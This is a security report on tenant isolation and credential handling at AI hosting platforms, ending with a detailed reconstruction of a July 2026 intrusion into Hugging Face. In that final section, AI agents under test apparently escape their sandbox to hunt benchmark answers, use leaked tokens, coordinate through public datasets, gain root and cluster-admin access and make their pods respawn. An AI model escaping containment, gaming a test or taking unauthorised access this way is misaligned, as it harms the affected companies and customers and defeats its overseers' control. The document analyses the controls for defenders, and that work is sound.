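On a Kubernetes cluster, an admission controller checks each new pod's settings before the pod starts and refuses it if it requests forbidden privileges, such as administrator rights or access to the host's disk. Intel's *Security* describes an inference container that would pass strict admission rules. It runs without administrator rights, contains no command shell, and does not run code supplied with a model unless the model needs it. Its one extra privilege lets it keep memory close to the right processor. But the container does not encrypt its traffic or check who is calling,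 so admission rules alone would leave the model open to anyone who could reach it. Intel therefore tells users to control access through the surrounding network.

Builds, previews and running applications need different permissions, which is a good reason to run them in separate environments.

| Stage | What it needs | What the platform can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Package downloads and write access to its own image | Other customers' images and most internal services |
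| Preview or conversion | One repository to read and one place to store results | Nearly all internet access and other customers' data |
| Running application | The outside services it calls and its own secrets | Write access to images and most internal services |

A single environment for all three would need every permission in the middle column, so a malicious dataset could use download rights that only builds require. Platforms may overlook previews because opening a dataset doesn't look like running a program. Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls they would use for a build machine.

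### Wiz's tests of Hugging Face

In April 2024 Wiz published two experiments that tested whether an ordinary Hugging Face user could get from a hosted workload to other customers' data. For the first, the researchers altered a copy of GPT-2 to run their code and uploaded it as a private model in the pickle format. Hugging Face's scanner marks such files as dangerous, but its inference service still ran the model and the code. The model answered ordinary questions normally, so its replies would not have revealed the change.

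The model's pod ran on a shared cluster, and the researchers used the metadata service from inside the pod to obtain the node's identity. Once the cluster accepted them as that node, they could list its pods and read secrets that allowed lateral movement (using access to one system to gain access to others). Wiz had seen the same weakness in other companies' clusters and called it a fairly common insecure default in Amazon's managed Kubernetes.

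The route described in Wiz's post used the pod's network path to credentials that only its node needed. The post mentions "container escape techniques", but this route did not depend on a kernel bug. Stronger kernel isolation alone would not have been enough, because a microVM with the same network path could have reached the same credentials.

It is less clear how far the researchers went. According to the main post, they could have gained access to other customers' models, but according to a shorter summary in Wiz's threat database, they did reach other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. Either way, they controlled a node's identity and several secrets, which is a serious failure of isolation.

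The second experiment used a Docker Space. The researchers' code could reach very little while the Space was running, but it could reach the shared image registry during the build. The registry did not limit access properly, so a build could read or overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a harmful version. The tight limits on running Spaces would not have prevented this, because the platform would have started the replacement as the customer's normal application.

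Wiz recommended a repair for each weakness:

- For the metadata service, Hugging Face should require the newer version of Amazon's protocol and set a hop limit, which restricts how many network steps a reply can travel. Programs on the node are one step away and pods are normally two, so with a limit of one the reply does not reach the pod.
- For the registry, Hugging Face should require a login even from internal systems and limit what each one can access. A build could then write its own image and nothing else.

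Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the attack. It also began using Wiz's products to look for known flaws and risky settings across its clusters, and built tools that fix some of these problems automatically, especially in Spaces. Wiz added that Hugging Face was checking the repairs through its annual penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Neither company gave technical details of how Hugging Face had separated the areas where models run. In July 2026 an attacker again moved from one worker to its node and then into several clusters, and Hugging Face responded with stricter admission controls.

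### Replicate and SAP AI Core

Wiz tested two other services in the same period. One was Replicate, which runs containers that customers build to package a model and its software. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a hostile container that had administrator rights inside its own boundary. Replicate's isolation worked in two respects, since the container could not easily reach the node and had no credentials for managing the cluster.

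Replicate ran a trusted program called "director" next to each model to pass it requests and collect the results. The two ran in separate containers but shared a network namespace (a container's view of the machine's network connections), as containers in the same Kubernetes pod normally do. This weakness let Wiz's container observe and interfere with the director's unencrypted traffic to a queue that held many customers' requests. The researchers redirected a request from a second account of their own, read its input and prediction, and showed that they could change the prediction.

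Replicate's staff knew that the internal traffic needed encryption but believed that network isolation gave them more time, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The company therefore delayed encryption, but its staff had overlooked the shared namespace, and nobody had checked that the isolation worked.

Replicate removed the special network privileges from all model containers on 2 February 2024, less than a day after discussing the fix with Wiz and just over two weeks after the first report. Since 20 February it has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. Either change alone would have blocked this attack, so a mistake in one should not expose customers' requests again. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

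SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models from the German software company SAP, had stricter rules. Customers could run their own code, but an admission controller refused pods with administrator rights, and a proxy limited each pod's network traffic. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the controller failed to block two settings. One gave the customer's container access to the proxy's configuration. The other let the container run under the proxy's user identity, which was exempt from the network limits.

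Several services on the internal network were open to anyone who could reach them. Six file stores holding customers' code and training data required no password. A server for installing software gave Wiz's researchers full control of the cluster, including access to customers' keys for their accounts with Amazon and other companies. Wiz concluded that stronger checks on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

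The episode also shows a weakness in rules that block known dangerous settings and permit everything else. An admission controller that accepts only a short list of approved settings would have rejected both overlooked settings. Some unusual but harmless workloads would then need a manual exception, which seems reasonable on a cluster that runs strangers' code.

SAP fixed one flaw in February 2024, but twelve days later Wiz reported two new ways around the repair. SAP completed the fixes on 15 May. A platform should therefore ask the people who found a flaw to test the repair before it considers the flaw resolved.

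Wiz also sees a problem in using Kubernetes to separate tenants, because customers' workloads and the platform's management systems remain connected through shared machines, identities and networks, and each connection needs its own protection. The three tests support this view, but they all come from one team that looks for isolation flaws and works for a company that sells cloud security. The tests show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how common they are.

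### When tenants share GPUs

The tests of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP relied on network access, credentials and settings. Flaws in NVIDIA's software have also let code break out of the container itself.

A container normally needs software on the host to give it access to a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this, and part of it runs on the host with administrator rights while the container starts. A flaw in this step can let a hostile container image take over the machine before the limits on the running container apply.

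NVIDIA released a fix for one such flaw in September 2024, but Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* found that it left systems open to attack. Yupeng's *CVE-2025-23359* (February 2025) reported a way around the fix that affected versions up to 1.17.3 and rated its severity at 8.3 out of 10. Version 1.17.7 still had a different flaw, which NVIDIA rated at 9.0. In July 2025 NVIDIA told users to install version 1.17.8, in a notice that the French academic security team CERT-Renater republished in its *Security Bulletin* (2025).

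Wiz estimated that the July flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). Many of those probably ran only their owners' containers, so the figure does not measure how many were open to strangers. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the danger is greatest at services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. An attacker who controls such a machine can steal or change the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz had already used similar flaws to reach customer data at Replicate and the cloud company DigitalOcean.

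Installing updates quickly is necessary, but until a fix is available, a platform depends on its other barriers. The researchers reported the July flaw on 17 May, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its notice 59 days later. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, in addition to the container. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, a hostile container that exploits this kind of flaw takes over only that customer's virtual machine.

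gVisor helps less with GPUs than with ordinary programs, because it has to pass many commands on to NVIDIA's driver on the host. A bug in that driver can remain within an attacker's reach even if gVisor handles everything else safely.

The main objection to separate virtual machines is the cost. On Hugging Face, a Space with one A100 GPU costs $2.50 an hour. Suppose five customers each need such a GPU 15% of the time, and their requests rarely overlap. One shared GPU would be busy 75% of the time and cost $2.50 an hour at that price. Five dedicated ones would cost

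5 × $2.50 = $12.50 an hour

and be idle 85% of the time. A platform that offers cheap or free GPU time has a strong incentive to share.

Customers can share a GPU without sharing a kernel. A platform can assign the whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine at a time and clear the GPU's memory between customers, though each switch adds a delay. It can also divide some NVIDIA GPUs into partitions with separate memory and assign them to different virtual machines. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that containers alone are not enough to isolate customers who cannot trust each other. The repeated flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit support its argument.

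### What platforms disclose about isolation

Several companies sell sandboxes that isolate AI agents using microVMs or gVisor. Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* specifies Firecracker microVMs, each with a private file system and limits on time, memory and processor use. DeepInfra also runs agents' code in microVMs. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a microVM for each agent on the user's computer, with further layers that control network access and credentials. Modal uses gVisor and offers GPU access, according to the news site Claw Times.

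Even sound isolation can't protect customers who give strangers access to their sandboxes. During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agent ran code in sandboxes at Modal because a customer had published an address that let anyone on the internet use them. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the attack had not compromised the company's platform or isolation (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is Modal's own assessment, but it fits how the agent got in. A platform could reduce the risk by requiring a login on such addresses unless the customer turns it off.

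A program needs an access token with permission to read a Hugging Face Job before it can contact a model running in that Job, according to the company's *Serve Models on Jobs*. Jobs stop after 30 minutes unless the user sets a different limit, which restricts how long a forgotten or hijacked Job can run. The documentation does not specify whether Jobs from different customers share a kernel.

Hugging Face's documentation also doesn't explain how its other hosted workloads are isolated. Its guide to Spaces lists the permitted network ports and the hardware, but not the isolation boundary. For Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face describes encrypted connections and three levels of access, but doesn't say what separates one customer's model from another's. "Dedicated" in the product's name could mean a separate container, virtual machine or physical machine. When partner companies run the predictions,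 Hugging Face refers users to each partner's security policy.

Hugging Face has also released hf-sandbox, an early tool that uses Jobs to run untrusted code, such as programs written by a language model. Hugging Face describes each sandbox as an "isolated, ephemeral container", meaning one that exists only for the task, but this description leaves open whether the container runs inside a virtual machine. The project's notes in *hf-sandbox* are inconsistent about whether the tool forwards the user's access token to the sandbox. According to the installation instructions, it does, but according to the security section, forwarding is optional and off by default. Users should check this before running hostile code, because any program in the sandbox could use a forwarded token.

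Baseten, which also hosts models, runs each one as a dedicated deployment and advertises container security, network controls and penetration testing. Baseten does not specify in that description what separates one customer's workload from another's either. Both Baseten and Hugging Face have passed SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company follows its stated security controls over a period of time. The audits offer customers some reassurance, but passing one does not show whether a customer's workload shares a kernel with a stranger's code.

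Platforms may prefer not to publish such details because they could help attackers. That is some reason to withhold exact software versions and internal addresses, but much less reason to withhold the type of boundary. Wiz's researchers worked out that they were in a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service soon after their model started running, and any customer who can run code can make similar observations. Companies deciding whether to put confidential models on a platform usually don't have permission to probe it this way. They would benefit from knowing whether tenants share a kernel or a GPU, whether builds run separately from applications, and which internal services a workload can reach.

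## Credentials and permissions inside the platform

An attacker who takes over a workload can use every credential the workload can read, even if the isolation boundary holds. Microsoft reconstructed one such theft from the records of its managed Kubernetes service. A malicious software package arrived in an inference pod, and 86 seconds later identity credentials had left the cluster. The attacker did not need to exploit a known software flaw or escape the container.

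The damage from stolen credentials depends on what they give access to. Credentials that can read only the model a pod serves expose that one model, while administrator credentials expose the whole cluster. Security engineers therefore try to give each person and program only the access its task requires, which is called the principle of least privilege.

### Kinds of credential

| Credential | Who issues it | How long it usually lasts | What it opens |
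|---|---|---|---|
| User token | The platform, at a user's request | Until the user deletes or replaces it | Some or all of the repositories the user can reach |
| Application secret | Often an outside company, such as an AI provider | Until someone replaces it | An account or database at that company |
| Machine identity | The cloud provider | Hours, with automatic renewal | The storage and services that the machine's role permits |
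| Service account | The cluster or the platform, for a program | From hours to indefinitely | Whatever an administrator has allowed that program to do |
| Signing key | The platform, for its own use | Often years | Every system that trusts its signatures |

The term "service account" has two meanings here. In Kubernetes, it is an identity that the cluster gives to a program. At Hugging Face, it is an identity that belongs to a customer organisation instead of one employee. Hugging Face has offered these accounts to Enterprise customers since June 2026, but companies had wanted something like them for years. In the forum thread *Organization API token deprecation*, the user frisokingma asked how a company should renew a token if the employee who owns it leaves.

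A stolen signing key can do the most damage. A stolen user token gives a thief only that user's access, but a thief with the key that signs access tokens can make new ones that the platform will accept as genuine. Cancelling the forged tokens achieves little because the thief can make more. The platform has to replace the key, which usually makes everyone's existing tokens invalid too.

### Designs that limit a theft

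Hugging Face's storage system grants narrow permissions. According to the company's *Authentication and Authorization*, a program needs a separate storage token for each repository and branch, and no token grants more access than the user has. Someone who stole the token used to upload the complaint-sorting model could not use it to change the researcher's other models.

A stolen credential is useless once it expires, so short lifetimes limit the damage. Zeabur, a small company that runs customers' applications, shows the risk of long-lived credentials. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and that nobody had changed them since January 2024. Zeabur missed these tokens when it replaced its credentials after a break-in in August 2026. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million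 stored settings from 321,810 accounts.

Short-lived credentials are still dangerous if their permissions are broad. Some of the tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026 lasted only 24 hours but let their holder start pods anywhere in a cluster, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. An automated attacker can do a lot in a day, or even in the 86 seconds of Microsoft's example.

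Platforms can also avoid passing secrets to programs as environment variables, the named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Many programs, including Spaces, receive their secrets this way, and a flaw that only lets a stranger read files on the server can expose them. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* (2024) describes two such flaws in Gradio, which researchers reported to Hugging Face in December 2023. The July 2026 agents got a dataset worker's secrets through a similar weakness, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security.

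Tailscale, which sells software for private networks, describes two alternatives. One is a vault that stores a long-lived credential, never reveals it, and uses it to issue short-lived ones. The other is a credential-injecting proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to requests after they leave the workload. An attacker who controls a Space could still send requests through the proxy, but could not copy the credential and use it elsewhere after losing control of the Space.

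Tailscale sells a proxy of this kind, so it has an interest in recommending one. But it acknowledges that few companies use these designs, because vaults that issue short-lived credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and "when security requires work, people don't do it." Most of Tailscale's customers have not yet looked at its proxy.

Signing keys can go in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request without revealing the key. An attacker who breaks into the server cannot copy the key, but can request signatures for as long as the server has permission. The platform should therefore restrict which programs can request signatures and record every request. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* warns that credentials stolen from a build system could have let an attacker sign and publish software as HashiCorp, a company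 whose tools manage servers and secrets. Nobody had found a malicious release at the time.

Hardware also brings practical problems. Tailscale can tie a computer's network key to its security chip, but had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of faults on some users' machines.

### One administrator credential or fifty

Suppose a platform has 50 clusters, each running workloads for 40 customers. A management program in every cluster holds an administrator credential. An attacker breaks into one of these programs and copies its credential.

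| After one theft | One shared credential | 50 separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters the thief can control | 50 | 1 |
| Customers exposed | 2,000 | 40 |
| Clusters that need a new credential | 50, all at once | 1 |

Separate credentials reduce the number of exposed customers by 98%. The shared credential is also risky because there are 50 places to steal it from. If each cluster has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

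1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

That is the yearly chance of losing all 50 clusters if they share a credential, but of losing at least one if each has its own. The thief would then have to steal 50 credentials to get them all.

Giving each cluster its own credential adds only about 49 hours of work a year if the platform has 50 clusters and replaces its credentials four times a year. Either design requires 200 cluster updates a year, but separate credentials mean creating and recording 200 new credentials instead of 4. At 15 minutes each, this takes 50 hours instead of 1. The platform also has to track 50 expiry dates, and missing one could lock its engineers out of a cluster. Automation would remove most of the manual work, but someone has to build and protect the system that issues the credentials.

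The benefit depends on storing each credential only where it is needed. If one workload can read a store that contains all 50, a thief who takes over that workload still gets all of them. Hugging Face had both weaknesses in July 2026. The agents read 136 keys from one store, and a credential shared between clusters gave them administrator rights on two clusters within a second.

An attacker can use a shared point of trust to move between companies as well as clusters. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an attacker used credentials from an Amazon cloud account associated with the data-processing company Qubole to enter several customers' cloud accounts. The customers had set up their accounts to trust Qubole's.

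### Lasso's search for tokens in 2023

Good internal design does little to protect a platform if users publish their tokens. In December 2023 the security startup Lasso Security reported 1,681 Hugging Face tokens exposed in code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face (TechTarget, *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*). The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and VMware. According to Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023), 655 users' tokens had write permission, 77 of them to organisations' accounts. An attacker with one of those 77 could have replaced an organisation's model with a harmful version.

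Lasso also tested organisation tokens, an older type that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had declared them obsolete, but they could still give access to private models, as Hemant reported for the news site Candid.Technology. Hugging Face's staff had said in the forum thread that they would keep the old tokens working until they could offer ones with narrower permissions.

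### The Spaces secrets incident and what changed

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that someone had gained unauthorized access to its Spaces platform that week. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) says the company suspected the intruder had read some Spaces' secrets, but does not explain how the intruder got in. The company revoked some Hugging Face tokens that were among those secrets, emailed their owners, and advised users to replace any other keys. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number of affected users was unconfirmed.

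Hugging Face described three changes as already made and a fourth as planned. The results by late 2026 are mixed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove organisation tokens | Complete, according to the 2024 notice |
| Protect Spaces secrets with a key management service | In place, according to the notice |
| Find more leaked tokens and cancel them | Partly in place; automatic cancellation covers Enterprise organisations |
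| Retire broad read and write tokens | Not complete as of August 2026 |

A key management service keeps encryption keys apart from the data they protect, so someone who copies only the stored secrets can't read them. But the service doesn't protect a secret once the platform has decrypted it for a running application. According to Heaton, the hosting company Railway warned in October 2026 that an intruder may have accessed its customers' encrypted settings and obtained some of them in decrypted form.

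Stored secrets have become a common target. Read and McCarthy (2026) report in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* that at least nine platforms for AI developers, including Fireworks AI and Lightning AI, disclosed incidents in one month. They link the attacks to the large-scale theft of access to AI models, in which the owners of stolen keys are billed for the thieves' usage.

The fourth change, replacing broad access tokens with narrower ones, has taken the longest. Hugging Face's broad tokens, which it calls "classic", can read or write everything their owner can. Fine-grained tokens, which can limit access to a single model, became the default in 2024. The company planned to retire the broad ones "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the broad ones could. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *User access tokens* still listed both types and recommended only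 fine-grained ones for production use. The company's latest feature announcements, from November 2026, include nothing about retiring broad tokens.

Organisations can reject broad tokens only on a paid Team or Enterprise plan. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* lists three policies: accept all tokens (the default), accept only fine-grained ones, or require an administrator's approval. An administrator can deny a token and later reverse the decision. Permanently revoking a token's access to the organisation requires the Enterprise plan.

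Even if Hugging Face retired the old tokens, users could still create new ones with broad permissions. In July 2026 it added ready-made sets of permissions for fine-grained tokens, including one called "Full Access", according to its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). A user in a hurry could choose that set and get a token about as dangerous as the old type. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by giving full-access tokens a short lifetime.

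### Secret scanning and automatic revocation

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. It can recognise many providers' keys by their prefix and length, then check with the provider whether a key still works, which removes most false alarms. Hugging Face runs the scanner TruffleHog on every upload to a public repository and emails the uploader if it finds a working secret. For Enterprise organisations, Hugging Face also cancels any of its own tokens as soon as they appear in a public repository.

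Truffle Security used its tool TruffleHog to search every public dataset on the Hub in 2026. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, by the company's founder, Ayrey, reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. These included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. Truffle Security benefits from showing that secret scanning is necessary, but it checked that each credential still worked.

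Most of the Hugging Face tokens had reached the datasets indirectly. Of those that the researchers could trace, about 700 came from text or code that someone other than the owner had collected, and 63 came from owners who had uploaded their own token by accident. Emailing the uploader doesn't help when the token belongs to someone else, because the uploader can't replace it. Owners who get a warning often ignore it.

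Deleting the file doesn't solve the problem either, because only cancelling the credential makes every copy useless. About 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and one key, which a user had pasted into a chatbot, appeared in 1,131.

Hugging Face can't do this for other companies' credentials. It was the largest single source of leaked Amazon cloud keys in a Truffle Security study, with 8,482, according to Techzine. Amazon says it warns the owners and may restrict leaked keys, but leaves it to customers to replace them. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of the 10,616 leaked keys rechecked in August 2026 still worked. The median working key was five years old.

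Hugging Face's own tokens are easier to deal with. Anyone who finds one can send it, without logging in, to a public address that cancels it everywhere and notifies the owner. The reply is the same whether or not the token exists, so an attacker can't use the address to test stolen tokens. Hugging Face's scanner could send every token it finds to this address, including those from free accounts. This would break some users' software without warning, but a stranger who finds the same token can already do that or much worse.

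Leaked credentials endanger the platform as well as their owners. An upload made with a leaked write token looks legitimate because the token is valid. If the token has enough permissions, a stranger can also read private models or run Jobs at the owner's expense. Running Jobs gives the stranger a foothold on the platform's machines under a respected customer's name. Leaked credentials can help an attacker even when they belong to other companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists third parties' publicly exposed credentials among the things the company's agents used to further their attack on Hugging Face.

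## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on the benchmark, ExploitGym, in which an agent tries to exploit 898 real software flaws. The benchmark's creators had no part in OpenAI's test, and Hugging Face did not know it was taking place.

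Many of the agents were working on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI later found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and switched off its safety filters to measure the most the models could do.

The measured extent of the intrusion is as follows:

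- Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 9 to 13 July.
- The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets.
- They went from running code in one pod to administrative access in under 13 hours.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the benchmark or to CyberGym, an older one.
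- Hugging Face found no public model, dataset or Space that they had altered.

The agents entered Hugging Face's infrastructure about two days into the four and a half days of activity. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions (44% of the total), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The figure of five datasets covers only customer content, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also read an internal database, service credentials and some of Hugging Face's own source code.

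### User tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the Hub. After confirming that the tokens gave write access, it shared them with the other agents, which could then upload files from real customers' accounts.

Other OpenAI agents had done something similar on 26 May, during unrelated research. They found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a Space that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July intrusion. The May incident shows that exposed tokens already let strangers use the platform under someone else's name.

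The control for this stage is to cancel a token as soon as it appears in public, but Hugging Face does this automatically only for Enterprise organisations. In June, Hugging Face added an option to publish without a stored token (Hugging Face, 2026), but this could not help with tokens that had already leaked.

Cancelling the 14 tokens would have stopped this stage but probably not the intrusion. Anyone can open an account and upload a dataset, so the agents could have tried the next step from a new account. The later weaknesses were more serious because they let an uploader's file affect Hugging Face's own machines.

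### Two flaws in dataset processing

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face dataset worker opened an HDF5 file that referred to data on the worker's disk. The worker read that data and returned it through the public dataset viewer, giving the agents the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included production credentials.

None of the agents' code had run at this point. An earlier attempt had failed because the dataset library checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones and refused to contact the cloud's metadata service. The check worked as designed but, as Hatagale explains, did not cover files on the local disk, which a worker could also read.

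Refusing outside references, or limiting which files the worker could open, would have stopped this step. A file-reading flaw would have revealed much less if the worker had held no valuable secrets. The agents also found a separate flaw that made a worker return a small piece of its memory, which a rule about file references would not have prevented.

The second flaw gave the agents control of the workers. A template is text with placeholders that a program evaluates and fills in. Hugging Face's loader accepted a template in a dataset setting that should have held a number, and evaluating that template could run Python code. An agent first used this to run a command on a worker at 16:07 UTC, about eleven and a half hours after the file read.

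The loader should have checked that the setting was a number and rejected anything else. A sandbox around the worker would have limited the damage from this and similar mistakes. Hugging Face had stopped running uploaders' scripts in the viewer for most datasets in 2023, but the remaining settings could still have the same effect.

Limiting the workers' outgoing traffic would have made them harder for the agents to use, but a list of permitted sites would not have been enough. The agents exchanged instructions and results partly through public datasets on the Hub, which the workers have to reach to do their job. The workers' permissions on the Hub therefore need to be narrow too.

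### Credentials within reach of the workers

The workers had access to several credentials they did not need for processing datasets. At 19:59 UTC, the agents used a fixed password from the workers' environment to open an internal database, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They read operational records there, including logs of searches in the dataset viewer. They wrote nothing to the database, and network records rule out a bulk download, as noze reports.

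The agents also used the metadata service to obtain the identity of the node a worker was running on. Wiz had reported a similar weakness to Hugging Face in 2024, and Hugging Face had said the issues Wiz found were resolved. It is unclear whether the earlier fix never covered these clusters or a later change undid it.

The node's identity alone gave limited access. One agent could use it to read information about the node and its own pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets. Other agents got further with tokens that the cluster had issued to programs on the nodes.

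Blocking every pod's access to the metadata service would have prevented the agents from using the node's identity. According to noze, Hugging Face did this across the cluster after the incident. The database password needed a different fix, such as a short-lived credential that can read only the records a worker needs.

### Permission to create pods anywhere

The storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods, had a role that let it create pods anywhere in Hugging Face's cluster. No admission rule blocked pods that asked for administrator rights or the host's disk. The agents used these two mistakes together to create a pod with access to the underlying machine, which gave them root access, or full control of it.

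The agents reached this point at 19:53 UTC on 11 July. According to Intelliway, they went from their first foothold to root access in 4 hours and 53 minutes, and they took over 11 nodes. Deleting individual pods would not have removed the agents, because they had arranged for new pods to replace any that disappeared.

Correcting either mistake would have blocked this route. If the driver's role had not included permission to create pods, the agents could not have used a stolen driver token to start one. If an admission controller had refused privileged pods, the agents could have created only ordinary ones and would still have had to break out of the containers. Making both changes is better because clusters change often and a later mistake could undo one of them.

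### One administrator credential for several clusters

At 20:23 UTC the agents read a single stored object that contained 136 keys. One was the credential for a connector, a program that gives staff access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given all its connectors the same credential and placed it in the most powerful group of Kubernetes administrators. At 22:43 UTC the agents used it to gain administrator rights on two clusters within a second.

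If each cluster had had its own credential, with only the permissions its connector needed, the intruders could not have moved between clusters as they did. The connector also gave a single caller a list of about 54 destinations. Hatagale suggests that the connector stop returning the full list, which would at least make it harder for intruders to find where to go next.

The other keys in the store led to different systems:

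- **A signing key.** The agents used it to create access tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine, and downloaded a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes from a user's account. A hardware module that never reveals the key would have prevented them from copying it.
- **A key to the staff's private network.** The agents used it to enrol machines in the network 181 times. Requiring a person to approve each new machine would have blocked this, at some cost to a company that starts and stops machines automatically.
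- **A key to the source code.** The agents downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one. A key for each repository, with read access only unless a program had to write, would have exposed less.

No single worker was supposed to have all this access. The agents gained it in steps, and each step depended on a credential or permission that was broader than necessary. Narrowing any one of them would have reduced the damage, although the agents might then have found another way.

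### Where the two companies' accounts differ

Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report came later. The two companies agree on the main sequence of events but not on several details. The table's information on Hugging Face comes from the company's own statements and from summaries by Intelliway, Hatagale and Dubach.

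| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How many nodes did the agents fully control? | 11 | At least one |
| Where did they have administrator rights? | On two clusters, through the shared credential | On one cluster, plus a privileged pod in another |
| When did they first run a command on the outside server they used as a base? | 04:01 UTC on 9 July | 08:30 UTC on 9 July |
| What happened to the source code? | Agents could write to a few repositories, but no unauthorised change shipped | Agents downloaded four repositories and modified one |
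| Who carried out the attack? | An agent | Many agents, using two models |

Some of these statements are compatible, since "at least one" does not contradict 11. OpenAI's report is inconsistent about administrator access, because it refers elsewhere to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Hugging Face's higher figures seem more reliable for its own systems, because it could inspect the machines and compare its records with logs it had recovered from the agents.

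The accounts also differ on the source code, which matters more to customers. According to OpenAI, an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated build, which contacted an outside address. noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its build process. Both statements could be true if the review looked at what remained after someone closed the pull request and deleted the branch. Dubach summarizes the finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised change reached users through released software.

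The attack looked to Hugging Face like the work of one attacker, but it involved multiple AI agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the models' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, refers to roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. It describes how agents joined the attack after finding an improvised message board. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

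Hugging Face also corrected its account. In its notice of 16 July, the company said the attack had begun with two ways of running code, but the later timeline begins with the file read, which ran no code. On 30 July the company stopped describing the five datasets as answer keys and instead called them files that appeared to be connected with the benchmarks.

### Which controls held

Several barriers limited the intrusion after the agents gained administrator access. Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. A list of permitted connections kept the agents out of the company's managed databases. Intelliway reports that no request to change Hugging Face's cloud systems succeeded.

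It is unclear how much the cloud controls did to prevent damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, said that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a test mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hatagale writes that permission rules blocked every real attempt to change something. Either way, an attacker who wanted to cause damage would have tested these controls much harder.

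The pull request containing the proposed code change stayed a draft, and nobody merged, released or deployed it. According to Intelliway, a rule about what the build system may run also blocked the agents' build script. Hugging Face later checked its published software packages and container images and found that they matched the expected hashes. This mattered to users because a harmful change to Hugging Face's software could have spread to many companies.

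The agents gained full control of the Modal customer's container that they used as their outside base, but Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI's report includes this statement, and Hugging Face edited its reconstruction to make the same point.

The lack of tampering found in public models and Spaces is harder to explain by controls alone. The agents had 14 user tokens with write access, so they could presumably have changed some public repositories, but they were looking for benchmark solutions and had little reason to alter other people's models. A criminal with the same tokens might have replaced a popular model with a harmful one.

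### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security signals and connect related ones. According to Hugging Face, these connections revealed the intrusion. But the system did not raise the alert's severity and page the staff on call, which delayed the company's response.

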